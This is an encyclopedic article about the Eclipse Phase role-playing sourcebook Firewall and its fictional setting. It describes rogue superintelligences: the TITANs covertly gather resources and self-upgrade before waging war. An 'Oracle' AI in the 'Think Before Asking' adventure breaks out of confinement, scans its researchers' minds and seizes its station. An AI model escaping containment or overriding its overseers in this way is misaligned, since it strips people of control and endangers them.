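# Firewall, the Eclipse Phase sourcebook about a secret network against existential risks

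## What is the Firewall sourcebook, and what world does it describe?

*Firewall* is a 2015 supplement to Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction horror role-playing game from the American company Posthuman Studios. It describes a secret organisation of the same name. In the game's future, a war with artificial intelligences has killed most of the population, and Firewall's members try to protect the survivors from extinction.

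In a tabletop role-playing game, a small group, usually four to eight people, makes up a story together by talking. Each player speaks and decides for one character. One person, the gamemaster, describes the places the characters visit, plays everyone they meet, and applies the rules when somebody tries something that might fail. Posthuman Studios' *Eclipse Phase* (2009), the core rulebook of the first edition, describes the form as part improvisational theatre, part storytelling and part game. Dice decide uncertain outcomes. For example, a player whose character wants to break into a computer rolls two ten-sided dice, reads them as a number from 00 to 99, and succeeds if the number is no higher than the character's skill.

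The core rulebook contains everything a group needs to play. A sourcebook is an optional addition that describes one part of the setting in more detail, usually with some new equipment and rules, and gamemasters use what they like from it. *Firewall* is therefore a reference work, and the people at the table come up with the plots.

### The world after the Fall

Rob Boyle and Brian Cross created Eclipse Phase after writing for *Shadowrun*, an older game with a dystopian near-future setting. Their premise is that a mind is information that a technician can record, store and load into another body, either grown or built. In the game's vocabulary, the mind is an ego, the body is a morph, a stored copy of the mind is a backup, and loading it into a new body is resleeving.

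"Lack", the short story that opens the core rulebook, shows what this is like for one of Firewall's agents. A woman's body wakes on a metal slab, and the person inside it, Sava, asks the technician what year it is. It is 10 AF, ten years "After the Fall". The body is second-hand and still has its previous user's craving for cigarettes. Sava's last backup is fourteen days old. Since then, another Sava has died on a mission for Firewall, and the new one doesn't know what happened. Firewall may have failed to recover the cortical stack, the implant in the corpse that held the missing memories, or it may have the memories and be withholding them.

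People with access to this technology can survive death, losing only money and some memories. Posthuman Studios therefore bases the game's horror on the loss of control over one's identity and perceptions and on the possible extinction of humanity, since a backup is little help against either.

In the game's setting, humanity has already come close to extinction in the Fall, a war against rogue military AIs called the TITANs that had become superintelligent. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Eclipse Phase* describes how the war stopped only when the machines left for the stars, taking millions of human minds they had uploaded by force. Humanity lost about 95% of its population, and the survivors abandoned Earth to the self-improving weapons that still roam it. Play begins ten years after the Fall.

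The game calls the survivors transhumanity, which includes ordinary humans, their altered descendants, animals that scientists have raised to human intelligence ("uplifts"), and AIs with broadly human minds. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a danger to transhumanity as a whole. Firewall therefore protects some AIs and fears others, so the game needs separate terms for them. The core rulebook's glossary, reproduced on the Eclipse Phase Rules Wiki, reserves plain "AI" for limited, specialised programs and uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a mind with faculties comparable to a human's or higher. A seed AI can also improve its own design, and so may grow far beyond human intelligence.

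The survivors live in settlements from Mercury to the edge of the solar system and disagree about how to live. Large corporations ("hypercorps") dominate the inner planets through a bloc called the Planetary Consortium. A military oligarchy rules the moons of Jupiter. Market-minded anarchists live in the asteroid belt, while collectivist anarchists have habitats beyond Jupiter, where Saturn's moon Titan is an electronic democracy. According to the core rulebook, outer-system habitats own "cornucopia machines" that can manufacture nearly anything, so people there trade in favours, information and creative work.

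Much of this setting comes from novels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces it to Charles Stross, Greg Egan, Alastair Reynolds, Richard Morgan and Walter Jon Williams, with older borrowings from Frederik Pohl and John Varley. The setting also draws on transhumanism, a real movement that, as the core rulebook defines it, endorses using technology to improve the human condition and to eliminate ageing, disease and involuntary death. Boyle dedicated the rulebook in part to "the anarchists and transhumanists", and in part to two people who died while he was writing about the defeat of death. So the creators like the technologies that ruined their imaginary world, and even when the book describes danger, the game never advocates going back to a safer, simpler life.

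### From seven pages to two hundred

Firewall mattered to Eclipse Phase well before it had its own book. In the core rulebook's default campaign, every player character is either a sentinel (an on-call Firewall agent) or a potential recruit. This gives the gamemaster a reason for characters as different as a Jovian soldier and an anarchist hacker to share a spaceship. The review site Cannibal Halfling Gaming calls Firewall the game's "core party conceit", meaning the premise that holds a group of characters together.

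The core rulebook spends only about seven of its roughly 400 pages on Firewall. One page is among the faction descriptions that players can read. The other six are in the gamemaster's chapter of secrets and have headings on Firewall's history, structure, cliques, methods and long-term goals. *FireWall* (2012), a post on an Austin gaming group's blog, appears to reproduce the page for players. It opens with the organisation's mantra, "There cannot be another Fall", and describes members who might come to blows over politics in any other circumstances.

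*Firewall* (Boyle, Dean and colleagues, 2015) expands those seven pages to 200 and credits ten authors. Boyle, Jack Graham and John Snead had also written the core rulebook. Ross Payton and Caleb Stokes came from elsewhere in horror gaming, and that summer they sat with Graham on a convention panel about weird horror. The other five are Nathaniel Dean, Sara Hood, Marc Huete, Jason Mical and Rhett Skubis.

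Posthuman Studios' *Firewall Electronic Release Date & Table of Contents!* set the PDF release for Thursday 2 April 2015. The publisher's catalogue dates the book to June 2015 and prices it at $49.99, but a notice among the news posts under Posthuman Studios' *Panopticon Print on Demand Available!* gives the hardcover a street date of 8 July. Alongside the PDF, Posthuman Studios sold a pack of artwork and character files, and three pieces of music by Scott Fox for groups to play during a session.

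The company releases the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, share and rework it for free, as long as they do so non-commercially, credit the publisher, and put the same licence on whatever they make from it. Boyle also offers the game's PDFs free on his own website and asks people who like them to buy something.

Most of the book describes Firewall's history, structure, current operations, notable members and places, and internal factions. The section on factions is long enough that Posthuman Studios released it as a separate preview before publication. Firewall recruits from every political camp, so its members bring their political disputes with them, and a gamemaster can build a whole campaign around sentinels who distrust the colleagues giving them orders.

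A further part covers other groups. Boyle and colleagues name four of them as rivals:

- The argonauts are scientists and engineers who want technology to be open to all and responsibly used. Posthuman Studios gave them a book of their own in 2017.
- The Jovians are the military regime around Jupiter.
- The Titanians are the citizens of the democracy on Titan.
- The ultimates are a movement devoted to perfecting the individual through discipline, and many of them work as mercenaries.

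Two of these are states, so the book presumably focuses on their secret services. The publisher describes all four as organisations that players may join, with their own secrets and operations. A group can therefore use the book to play Firewall's competitors and see Firewall from outside.

The rest is game material, including new gear and new traits, which are advantages or flaws that a player chooses when creating a character. It also includes sixteen sample characters with their statistics, for players who want to start at once.

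### Who is speaking

Eclipse Phase books often have a character from the setting narrate the setting text. The second edition credits its survey of the inner planets, Eclipse Phase's *Inner System Polities*, to "Moxie Harper, Firewall Sentinel". Harper is opinionated, and describes one ageing lunar alliance as "your grumpy Indian dad who is also a Swiss banker". The second edition's chapter on the organisation, Eclipse Phase's *Firewall*, uses "we" throughout. Posthuman Studios' descriptions of the 2015 book do not identify a narrator, so the second edition is the clearer example.

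The habit affects how far a reader should trust the text. The second edition's chapter states that "No other organization is in a position to thwart these dangers" and explains that Firewall hides its work because most people will sleep better without knowing. The claim would be settled if it came from the game's designers, but coming from Firewall it is the self-justification of a group that answers to nobody. The 2015 book's pages on rival organisations give some reason to doubt the claim.

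The first edition partly remedies this by separating what people in the world believe from what actually happened. Its core rulebook gives all readers a history chapter called "A People's History of an Unfortunate Universe", a title that echoes openly partisan history-writing. "The True History of the TITANs" comes some 300 pages later and is for the gamemaster only. In a related division, the first-edition sourcebooks put the rules in separate "Game Information" sections. A claim about Firewall is more reliable when it comes from the gamemaster's pages than from a member explaining the organisation to a recruit. Even then, groups don't have to follow it, since the core rulebook encourages them to change the setting as they please.

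### The later books

In 2016, Posthuman Studios followed *Firewall*, which covers the people who respond to disasters, with *X-Risks*, which covers the disasters themselves. Posthuman Studios' *The electronic version of X-Risks is now available!* describes a catalogue of more than sixty creatures and machines, along with material on extinction threats "from AIs and aliens to nanoplagues and wormholes".

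*Transhumanity's Fate* (2016), a third product of the period, moves Eclipse Phase to a simpler set of rules and narrows the game to Firewall alone. Its designers had to decide which parts of a very large setting to keep, and they chose to make the game about "the organization of anti-x-riskers". The phrase comes from their notes, which appear on the same page as Posthuman Studios' *A Look at Eclipse Phase and DriveThruRPG's "Metal List"*.

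Firewall remained central to the game's second edition, which came out in 2019. The rulebook has sixteen sample characters in four teams of four, all suitable for Firewall missions. One team in *Core Campaigns* includes Sava, a freelance special-operations agent with the same name as the narrator who woke on the slab in the 2009 book.

The publisher lists the 2015 book in a series of older titles that still work with the game's second edition because they contain few rules. Posthuman Studios' *Firewall (SolArchive)* describes the book as mostly setting material, which remains compatible. The bodies, gear and other rules may be out of date but are easy to convert, and the sample characters also need converting.

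### Sales and reception

Signed and dated reviews of *Firewall* are scarce. Critics have written about *Eclipse Phase* itself, which won the Origins Award for best role-playing game of 2009 and an ENnie Award for its writing, but they have written little about its supplements.

The best evidence of how the book did is sales information from its publisher, Posthuman Studios. DriveThruRPG, the main online shop for role-playing PDFs, gives titles metal rankings based on sales. *Firewall* was at Gold later in 2015. In the spring of 2016, Posthuman reported that it had reached Platinum after only eleven months, the most recent of six Eclipse Phase titles at that level.

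That is a good result for a supplement, but the ranking is a rough measure. It ignores how long a title has been on sale and leaves out complimentary copies. Some of the company's other large books ranked lower for reasons unrelated to demand. Many readers had got *Transhuman* through a crowdfunding campaign, and sales of *Sunward* and *Gatecrashing* were split between two versions. The company did not publish how many copies of *Firewall* it sold. For scale, Posthuman Studios' *Posthuman 2010 Year End Review* put sales of the core game at 5,376 copies in its first fourteen months.

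*Firewall* may have found buyers partly because it had few rules and gave a group a job to do. Cannibal Halfling Gaming's *Eclipse Phase In-Depth* praises the game's worldbuilding and places the first edition among the games "that people love to read but never manage to play". The first edition's rules were complicated, and it was not always clear what a group should do with so much setting.

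## What does Firewall guard against?

In a briefing on Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki, a fan site, a Firewall member called Cacophonous names four major active threats: exhumans, the exsurgent virus, the Factors and the TITANs. The site doesn't name the book that the briefing comes from. The gamemaster's chapter of the first-edition core rulebook connects these threats, though most people in the game's world see them as separate. In its secret history, an alien virus corrupted the TITANs, the Factors are a species that survived the same virus, and many exhumans want to follow the TITANs wherever they went.

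### The TITANs

In Eclipse Phase's core rulebook, the United States Department of Defense builds the TITANs (Total Information Tactical Awareness Networks) for warfare between computer networks. The designers let the system improve itself so it could keep up with enemy defences, but the military ran only part of it, and only for defence, until war broke out. The war had human causes, including inequality and the careless use of new technology. Once the military switched on the rest of the system, the TITANs' intelligence grew exponentially.

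At first the TITANs were curious, and neither kind nor hostile. They slipped into human networks, learned nearly everything people knew, and diverted resources to themselves through "government projects" that followed every proper procedure. When human knowledge ran out, they looked for other minds. They noticed faint signs that someone had tampered with the solar system, sent drones to investigate, and found a buried alien device. When they tried to get into it, they released a digital virus that rewrote their purposes within days.

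The device was a trap, which the core rulebook attributes to an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) that is older than the Sun and probably began as an artificial intelligence. The ETI has left probes in every star system. Each one lies dormant until a local civilisation builds something like a seed AI, then lures the AI in and infects it, and the AI turns on its makers. Few species survive, which is the game's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in a galaxy that has had plenty of time to produce them.

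The rulebook leaves the ETI's motive to the gamemaster and offers five suggestions. The ETI may be removing rivals, for example, or weeding out aggressive species so that cautious ones inherit the galaxy. In a version called "Enlightenment", the virus gives the TITANs a deeper understanding of the universe rather than corrupting them, and they reason that they should forcibly upload as many minds as possible and move on. This version makes the TITANs a more troubling enemy, because they would have understood exactly what they were doing.

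In the Fall, the TITANs captured whole cities to collect their inhabitants' minds. Flying drones called headhunters cut off people's heads and carried them to uploading facilities. But according to the core rulebook, people caused much of the destruction. Nuclear strikes aimed at the TITANs killed millions, and human factions kept fighting each other even after they understood what they were facing. Almost nobody in the setting knows the full story, and the official account is that the machines alone were to blame.

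According to the rulebook, nobody can know how the TITANs would have turned out without the alien virus, but they probably would not have been friendly. Their designers had hardwired them to improve themselves, protect themselves and overcome opposition, had built them to serve one side, and had never raised them among people. The rulebook does not treat the infection as an excuse for the TITANs or the people who built them.

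The second edition makes the builders look worse. In Eclipse Phase's *The TITANs' Legacy*, the system exists to help the American government keep its "authoritarian grip". It searches bank reports, medical records, internet searches and social media for threats at home and abroad. Evidence also suggests that the TITANs were upgrading their own hardware years before the Fall, perhaps with help from someone unknown. Investigators have identified a few of them. Cronus, the first, was a strategist. Theia, which may be a merger of several systems that had forecast financial markets, handled the logistics of the secret build-up.

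Both editions have the TITANs leave through the Pandora gates, wormhole gateways that they probably built, and both let the gamemaster decide why. The Prometheans may have fought them to a standstill, or the ETI may have recalled them. Some TITANs may still be hiding in the solar system, where their machines remain, mostly dormant. They abandoned a project to turn all of Saturn's moon Iapetus into a computer.

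### The exsurgent virus

The Exsurgent virus is still active even though the TITANs have left, so Firewall's agents are more likely to encounter the virus than to encounter the TITANs, its most famous victims. It began as computer code. After gaining access to the TITANs' knowledge of human biology, it took on three more forms, each with its own infection rules in the core rulebook.

The digital virus breaks into a system like a skilled hacker, copies itself, and attacks any AI or uploaded mind running there. A victim who notices in time can only shut down, restart and hope to resist the next attack. The biological nanovirus consists of microscopic machines that pass between living bodies by touch, breath, injection or food. They can survive for days in an empty room, and an infected person becomes contagious within twelve hours. A nanoplague is a swarm of tiny robots, often from a hijacked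 manufacturing machine, that rebuilds people and equipment molecule by molecule. It can attack synthetic bodies as well as living ones, though its victims don't usually pass it on.

The fourth form is the basilisk hack, which attacks a mind through what it perceives. Just as flashing lights can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, certain images or sounds in the game can exploit flaws in how any brain processes its senses. The mildest hacks cause vomiting, convulsions or stupor for a minute or more. Others paralyse the victim for up to ten minutes while they rewrite the mind, but fail if a companion breaks the exposure in time. A third kind, nicknamed "You gotta believe me", plants a single command that the victim later carries out, believing it was their own idea. Most people in the setting use augmented reality, which lays computer images over their vision, so the virus can reach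 them by hacking the feed. *The Exsurgent Virus*, from Eclipse Phase's second edition, adds that one hacked feed could reach thousands of viewers at once, or a single person in a crowd.

The core rulebook describes four strains of the virus, which have different effects. These include the mindstealer, which takes over a mind in minutes, and the xenomorph strain, which also changes the body into an alien creature over hours or days. The Watts-Macleod strain gives its victims psychic abilities and appears to do nothing else, although nobody is sure.

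The book gives the most attention to the haunting strain, which is the slowest. For about three months, the victim may notice only strange dreams and urges, while their personality grows a little colder each week. After that, they usually realise that something is influencing them, but the virus blocks their attempts to get help. At around six months, the gamemaster takes over the character from the player. Since Firewall's standard policy is to kill infected people, a player whose character suspects they are infected has good reason to hide it from the rest of the team.

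In the second edition, the argonauts discovered that many seemingly separate plagues of the Fall were one virus, and they now maintain the tests that every major habitat runs on newcomers. This screening contains most outbreaks but does not prevent new ones. Eclipse Phase also describes an agreed ban on research into TITAN weapons, but hypercorps and others almost certainly break it in secret. Samples of the virus sell for very high prices on the black market.

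### Exhumans, Factors and careless companies

Exhumans are people who want to leave humanity behind and become something higher. In the core rulebook's two examples, neurodes have turned their bodies into walking brains in hard shells, and predators have redesigned themselves to sit at the top of the food chain. A few predators eat people. The experimental changes often damage exhumans' minds, and some come to despise the species they left and raid isolated settlements. On the published evidence, they seem to threaten individual habitats more than everyone. The larger worry is that one of them becomes vastly more intelligent. The *X-Risks* chapter of Eclipse Phase's second edition treats this as the same kind of threat as a new seed AI.

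The Factors are alien traders who resemble slime moulds up to two metres long. Hundreds or thousands of them can merge into one colony that thinks as a group. They evolved from trap-setting predators and rarely take open risks. They survived their own disaster with superintelligent machines and now use no AI. They also warn transhumanity against seed AI and the Pandora gates. The core rulebook tells gamemasters that the Factors know about the ETI and its virus but have never mentioned either. Firewall therefore has grounds for suspicion, even though the Factors' advice is sound and they haven't attacked anyone.

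Companies add to all of these dangers by taking risks for profit. They send explorers through the gates hoping to find something valuable, and they collect the TITANs' leftovers. In Eclipse Phase's second-edition chapter, some anarchists count the whole economic system as an existential risk because it depends on endless growth and rewards exploitation. The chapter also lists natural dangers, such as gamma-ray bursts, but it calls transhumanity its own biggest threat because each major power has enough weapons to kill everyone who is left.

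The second edition's advice on running a Firewall campaign lists eleven of the organisation's operations and cases (research and planning projects). Operation FUMIGANT hunts sleeper cells of infected people on the Moon, and Operation VINEGAR gathers intelligence on the Factors. Case YELLOW KING studies recovered TITAN technology, so Firewall takes some of the risks it fears from the hypercorps.

### The seed AIs on Firewall's side

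Firewall's deepest secret is that it has its own seed AIs, the Prometheans, which were the first true seed AIs. In the core rulebook, a research group called the Singularity Foundation created them years before the Fall. The group let them grow gradually and carefully designed their goals so that they would see themselves as part of the transhuman family and act in its interest. The researchers hoped that friendly AIs could protect humanity if somebody else built an unfriendly one.

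The plan partly worked. During the Fall the Prometheans secretly fought the TITANs, contained much of the virus, and saved millions of people and perhaps the whole species. But the TITANs destroyed some of them, and the virus, which could infect friendly AIs as easily as hostile ones, turned others hostile. The survivors mostly stay in isolated, well-defended systems and limit their own growth, because they worry about what more intelligence might do to them. They also hide from most of Firewall and from the public, which would probably panic. They have separate personalities and sometimes work against each other.

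The second edition is less reassuring about the Prometheans. Eclipse Phase's *The Prometheans* gives them varied origins, some of them unknown, and describes them as "at least moderately friendly" to transhumanity's interests. Firewall therefore has to rely more on how they have behaved so far than it does in the first edition, where it can trust them because it knows who designed them and how.

### The Oracle on Fornjot

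A third kind of seed AI appears in *Think Before Asking* (Sandberg, 2010), an adventure for the first edition. In it, a company tries to avoid the question of friendliness by building an AI that does nothing but answer questions truthfully.

The company, Naos, is a small lunar hypercorp that is losing business to rivals on Mars. Its senior researcher, Toshiro Driscoll-Toyoda, wants to build an "Oracle", a superintelligence that never acts in the world, which is highly illegal. Driscoll-Toyoda suspects he helped create the TITANs, feels guilty about it, and believes transhumanity will die out without a superintelligence on its side. He knows he may be repeating his mistake. Naos agrees to the project and hires mercenaries to seize the home of a small religious sect on Fornjot, an icy moon of Saturn six kilometres across. The mercenaries put the sect's twenty members into storage, and copies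 of the Naos researchers move into the empty bodies. Naos isolates the experiment, watches it from a distance and prepares to destroy the site if anything goes wrong.

One Oracle notices that all the questions and tests seem to be parts of a larger question that nobody has asked. To find that question, it breaks out of confinement and scans the researchers' brains. It concludes that they really want to know whether a safe oracle can be made. It takes over the station, checks that the world it has reached is the real one, answers "No", and waits for the next question.

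The Oracle writes its answer directly into the researchers' minds, along with a long report that proves it mathematically. When Firewall's agents arrive, one researcher is floating dead outside the airlock, and another has locked himself in with drugs and alcohol. The security chief has gone mad, copied himself into about ten bodies, and now leads them in hymns. Driscoll-Toyoda is hiding from this choir and curls up whenever anyone reminds him of the Oracle.

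According to Sandberg, the machine has no malice and hasn't malfunctioned. It has no ambitions or interest in its own survival, and it stays passive until it hears something it regards as a question. In that sense the project succeeded perfectly. The TITANs became murderous after an alien virus changed their goals, but the Oracle kept the goal its designers gave it, and Driscoll-Toyoda is still proud of that. The harm comes from how far it will go to get an answer right. Asked for the digits of pi, it would probably start converting the solar system, and then the galaxy, into computers. Asked whether God exists, it would probably force its way into the asker's mind to learn what they meant by "God". If it still couldn't answer, it would search or remake the universe until it could. While it works on a question, it defeats anyone who interferes.

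The players don't know any of this at the start. Firewall sends them to trace an antimatter warhead that somebody smuggled past a station near Saturn five months earlier. The Prometheans picked the case because it resembled others that had mattered, though they couldn't say why. Nobody tells the agents that the Prometheans were involved. The trail leads through a swarm of anarchist habitats to Fornjot, where Naos has hidden the warhead in the ice.

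The players do best if they ask the Oracle nothing, collect what they can and leave. They can rescue the sect members still frozen in the station's computers. They can also take the researchers' minds, and Firewall might recruit Driscoll-Toyoda after treatment. But Naos will send hunters after anybody who knows so much. The files hold enough evidence to turn the Planetary Consortium against Naos, or to let Firewall blackmail the company. The next adventure could be an investigation of Naos or a hunt for its mercenaries.

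Players who would rather destroy the Oracle can set off the warhead by hand. They die in the explosion and come back from backups, but Firewall may not learn what happened on Fornjot. It may send them, or another team, to retrace the whole investigation, with the mercenaries as the only remaining link to Naos. Blowing up the station's computers is less certain to work, since Sandberg suggests that in a conflict the Oracle should turn out to have moved elsewhere minutes before. The players could also expose the Oracle to the exsurgent virus, for instance through an infected teammate. The Oracle is very vulnerable to the virus, which might destroy it or turn it into a new source of infection for everything near Fornjot.

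If a player asks a dangerous question and the group can't stop the Oracle, they have released a new TITAN. The next adventure is a war around Saturn. Refugees flee as the Oracle subverts habitats, and it has probably foreseen any weapons the locals have kept in reserve. Sandberg also offers an ending he expects to annoy the players, in which the whole mission was a simulation Firewall ran to test them as recruits.

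Even after a clean escape, Firewall's members disagree about the Oracle's report. Sandberg has the pragmatists welcome it as a tool because it describes imperfect but very powerful ways to confine a superintelligence. The conservatives don't want anyone to use it because it could contain a hidden basilisk hack. One chapter of the report could also give people a reason to doubt the Prometheans. It argues that, for a large class of minds, no method can reliably protect a mind's motives through repeated self-improvement. Sandberg doesn't apply this to the Prometheans, but their friendliness depends on their motives surviving that process.

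## How does Firewall work, and what does it do to people?

Firewall's founders had been warning of disasters like the Fall for decades before it happened. Eclipse Phase's core rulebook traces the organisation to three groups. The Lifeboat Institute, a non-profit, studied anything that might wipe out humanity, from asteroid strikes to pandemics. The JASONs were scientists who advised the United States government, and many later broke with governments and hypercorps to form the argonauts. The Singularity Foundation built the Prometheans. The second edition's chapter on Firewall adds several more groups, including Bletchley Park, a British agency whose job was to fight hostile digital life.

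In the second edition, the war pushed these groups into a loose network, and they moved from research to direct action. Soon afterwards the survivors met at X-Mode, a secret, invitation-only conference in virtual reality, and set up the Eye, an encrypted social network. Over the following months its users worked out what they believed and how they would operate. They agreed that the work had to go on, and that none of the new governments could do it or be trusted with it. In AF 1 they met again at X-Mode 2 and formed a single organisation, Firewall. In some ways it still resembles an online community more than an army.

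### An operation from start to finish

Suppose a swarm of self-copying nanobots gets loose in a small habitat. In the second edition's chapter, the first person to notice is probably a scanner, a proxy who searches news, network traffic and private channels for anything odd. In the core rulebook, scanners also have taps inside government and corporate communications. The second edition says colleagues blame scanners for whatever they miss, and the core rulebook says scanners are held accountable for false alarms.

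The scanner's server (the working group of proxies that covers the region or subject) then approves an operation, usually by vote or consensus. A proxy called a router takes charge. The router studies the intelligence, chooses a cell (a small team of sentinels), gets other proxies to arrange bodies, credit and cover stories, and activates the team. The sentinels have to go at once and invent their own excuses for disappearing.

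Other proxies support them from a distance. Registers find the money through investments, creative accounting or theft. Crows, the scientists, work out what the swarm is. Some run Firewall's secret laboratories, but much of the research depends on crows misusing equipment at their day jobs. A vector, or hacker, can break into the habitat's systems and watch over the team during the mission. The second edition warns new sentinels that their vector will probably be the only dedicated help they get.

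In the core rulebook, Firewall sends as few people as it can and prefers to use other organisations' resources. In one example, a sentinel who heads a department at a company called Starware has spent years negotiating a contract to ship spacecraft parts to the Jovians. The deal brings a promotion and a raise, and the sentinel can now skim money for Firewall and smuggle agents into habitats that are very hard to enter. Firewall would risk such a valuable position only in the worst emergencies. *Firewall Methods* (2012), a version of the rulebook's text on the Austin gaming group's blog, adds that Firewall carries out many operations through freelancers who don't know what they are working for.

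Firewall also hides caches of equipment around the solar system. A large habitat may have several, and the router reveals the one with the heavy weapons only if the team really needs it.

If the sentinels can't stop the swarm, the router can call in erasers, who are proxies with heavy weapons and combat bodies. The core rulebook calls them "erasure squads" and allows them to bomb a settlement from orbit to keep a nanoswarm from reaching a larger one. Risk-assessment software calculates how bad things must get before Firewall uses this kind of force. In the most dangerous cases, a Promethean, a seed AI that most of Firewall's members don't know exists, makes the calculation and decides when to withdraw the team and "thermally cleanse" the site.

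Finally, filters hide what happened by blaming an accident, a company or an unlucky individual. In the first edition they are "social engineers", nicknamed the "Ministry of Disinformation", and they usually vote electronically on who to blame if there is time.

A board of other proxies reviews any failed mission. Firewall pays for new bodies for the sentinels who died, but according to the core rulebook, the choice of body, and sometimes the age of the backup, depends partly on the router's whim.

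### Decisions without a leader

Nobody runs Firewall. In the core rulebook, all proxies are equals, and one who wants something done has to persuade the others and then usually has to do the work. This arrangement owes a good deal to Firewall's many anarchists, who dislike hierarchy and have to reconcile their wish for open, democratic decisions with belonging to a secret society.

Proxies move to another server after a year so that no server becomes somebody's private power base. In the second edition, this is usual rather than required, and proxies can change roles within a server instead. The second edition adds that the practice also keeps a server from depending so heavily on one person that it can't survive that person's death or betrayal.

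The editions also differ on voting. In the core rulebook, all the proxies vote electronically on major decisions. In the second edition, any proxy can make a proposal, but 500 others must support it before it goes to a vote. General votes are therefore rare, and individual servers plan and carry out most operations without asking anybody else.

Under the core rulebook, proxies can act first when there is no time to consult, but they later face a review by their peers, who can reprimand, punish or commend them. The review restrains proxies who expect to keep working in Firewall, but it comes too late for the residents of a habitat that an erasure squad has bombed. Outsiders also have no part in it. Some members suspect that Firewall's equality is a sham, and there are rumours that a secret council of proxies withholds important knowledge.

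### The server that belonged to Project Ozma

Cacophonous, the proxy who narrates most of the second edition's chapter, assures recruits that an enemy would have to control 50.1% of Firewall's members to take it over. Cacophonous considers this practically impossible because no server can see the whole organisation.

The figure doesn't fit the voting system in the same chapter. Only proxies vote, and most members are sentinels, so an enemy could win every vote by controlling much less than half the membership. It might not even need to win votes, because a single server can do so much on its own.

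The chapter's other narrator, a router called Achberger, tells a story that makes the figure look even less reassuring. In AF 6, members discovered that a proxy on Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, had edited the memories of some subordinates. The factions spent months quarrelling when they should have been dealing with threats. Then somebody exposed a prominent server as a front for Project Ozma, a rival secret agency. In *Project Ozma Campaign*, a player, Axel the Chimeric, describes Ozma as doing much the same work as Firewall but with a rigid hierarchy. Ozma's infiltrators hadn't caused the scandal, but they had done everything they could to make it worse, and Achberger thinks they could have destroyed Firewall.

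They did this with one server, nowhere near a majority. Cacophonous's figure is for an enemy that wants to command Firewall, whereas Ozma only had to set Firewall's members against each other. The separation between servers may even have helped, since few outsiders would have known what was normal in that server. Achberger doesn't explain how this fits with the yearly rotation, which should have either brought honest proxies into the false server, where they might have noticed something, or moved Ozma's people into other servers.

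Still, Firewall found the infiltrators and survived, which is some evidence that its design works. The second edition similarly advises gamemasters that Firewall as a whole can withstand infiltrators and traitors, though they may compromise or destroy individual cells and servers.

### Five ways to save transhumanity

Both editions describe the same five factions, which the core rulebook calls cliques. The second edition's account comes from Achberger, who belongs to the pragmatists and calls them the "cool kids", so it isn't entirely fair to the other factions.

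The backups believe that something like the Fall will happen again and that Firewall will sooner or later meet an enemy it can't defeat. They want some people to survive anyway. They hide supplies, build emergency habitats, store copies of minds and search for habitable planets beyond the Pandora gates. In the core rulebook they also favour sending ships that carry uploaded minds and manufacturing machines to other stars. This plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on guessing the next threat correctly. Many backups come from the Lifeboat Institute. People ignored the institute's warnings before the Fall, so even Achberger thinks they should listen this time.

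Conservatives would rather destroy a danger early and use far too much force than too little. Many are former soldiers or intelligence officers who lived through the war. They oppose the use of alien and TITAN technology, and they distrust asyncs, the people who gained psychic powers from the Watts-Macleod strain of the exsurgent virus. In the second edition they are suspicious of AGIs too. Their best argument is that too much force kills people who might have lived, while too little could kill everyone. Achberger credits them with some of Firewall's most important discoveries about the TITANs. Achberger also recommends a conservative server called Arrow of Paris to anyone looking for a weakness in TITAN technology, but doubts that its members will answer.

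Pragmatists, the majority in the second edition, will use whatever works. They argue that nobody can foresee every threat, so Firewall needs every advantage it can find, including weapons taken from its enemies. Achberger cites the organisation's early history, when fear kept some members from working with AGIs, asyncs and even uplifted animals. Firewall lost people who could have helped when it badly needed them.

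The pragmatists seem to have won on AGIs, at least. A player in slickMundane's forum thread, *AGI firewall operatives*, reports that the 2015 sourcebook includes numerous AGI sentinels. The case for using TITAN relics is weaker because, according to the core rulebook, most new outbreaks of the exsurgent virus start when somebody tampers with one. Achberger proposes doing the research in a quarantined laboratory on the moon of an unregistered planet, which would at least keep an accident far from most people.

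Mavericks barely count as a faction. In the core rulebook, they are individualists who take risks and spend Firewall's resources without permission. In the second edition, most are disillusioned sentinels, and some believe Firewall is doomed but intend to keep fighting to the end. Achberger values them because they will challenge anybody about anything, which makes it harder for the rest to become complacent.

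Structuralists want proper ranks, written procedures and defined objectives. Their best argument is the scandal on Hyperion, where a proxy abused subordinates although Firewall had deliberately avoided a formal hierarchy. According to Achberger, the structuralists and the mavericks both emerged as factions after the scandal.

A small minority of structuralists would go further and make Firewall public, hoping to gain popular support and more money. Achberger asks which government would welcome an unknown number of hackers and financial criminals. Titan might, since the core rulebook says most Titanians who know about Firewall don't object to its work but think somebody should rein it in and make it legitimate. Members elsewhere would be in more danger, because the Jovian regime uses extreme measures against any hint of Firewall activity and nearly all the inner-system powers regard it as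 an illegal operation with anarchist leanings.

### The people it uses

Nobody can apply to join Firewall. In the core rulebook, a proxy usually picks a candidate who has a useful skill, job or security clearance. A sentinel can also recruit someone during a mission, but then shares responsibility for whatever the newcomer does.

A candidate who accepts cannot back out. Firewall may search the recruit's past, test their loyalty, or copy their mind and interrogate the copy. It may also use psychosurgery, a technique for working directly on a mind, to put the recruit through extreme situations and find their breaking point. A Promethean with a talent for judging character analyses many candidates.

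Firewall makes sure that those who fail remember nothing about it. It either alters their memories or kills them in a way that forces them to return from an earlier backup, without those memories. They wake up with a gap in their memory and no way to find out that they once agreed to join Firewall.

Recruits who pass receive a code name and a false identity, and they must give Firewall a backup of their minds. The blog's copy of the recruitment rules, *Firewall Sentinels* (2012), requires them to update this backup regularly. Firewall uses the backup to revive dead agents, but it can also question the backed-up mind if it needs to interrogate the agent.

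Even sentinels who complete a mission can lose their memory of it. The core rulebook describes equipment caches so dangerous that Firewall can't let the sentinels who used them remember where they are. After the mission, the router has everyone's cortical stack destroyed and restores the team from backups made before it began. This gives Sava, the agent in "Lack" with two weeks missing, good reason to be suspicious.

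This practice also weakens the reviews meant to keep proxies honest. The sentinels on a mission are often the best witnesses to what their router did, but that router can authorise destroying their memories. If the filters have also falsified the public record, the reviewers may have little evidence besides the accounts of the proxies they are judging.

Sentinels can lose their memories, and when a mission goes badly wrong, an erasure squad may also remove every trace of Firewall's involvement and leave them to take the blame. If a squad bombs a settlement, bystanders with backups elsewhere may lose only recent memories, but the others die permanently. Firewall then frames somebody else for the attack.

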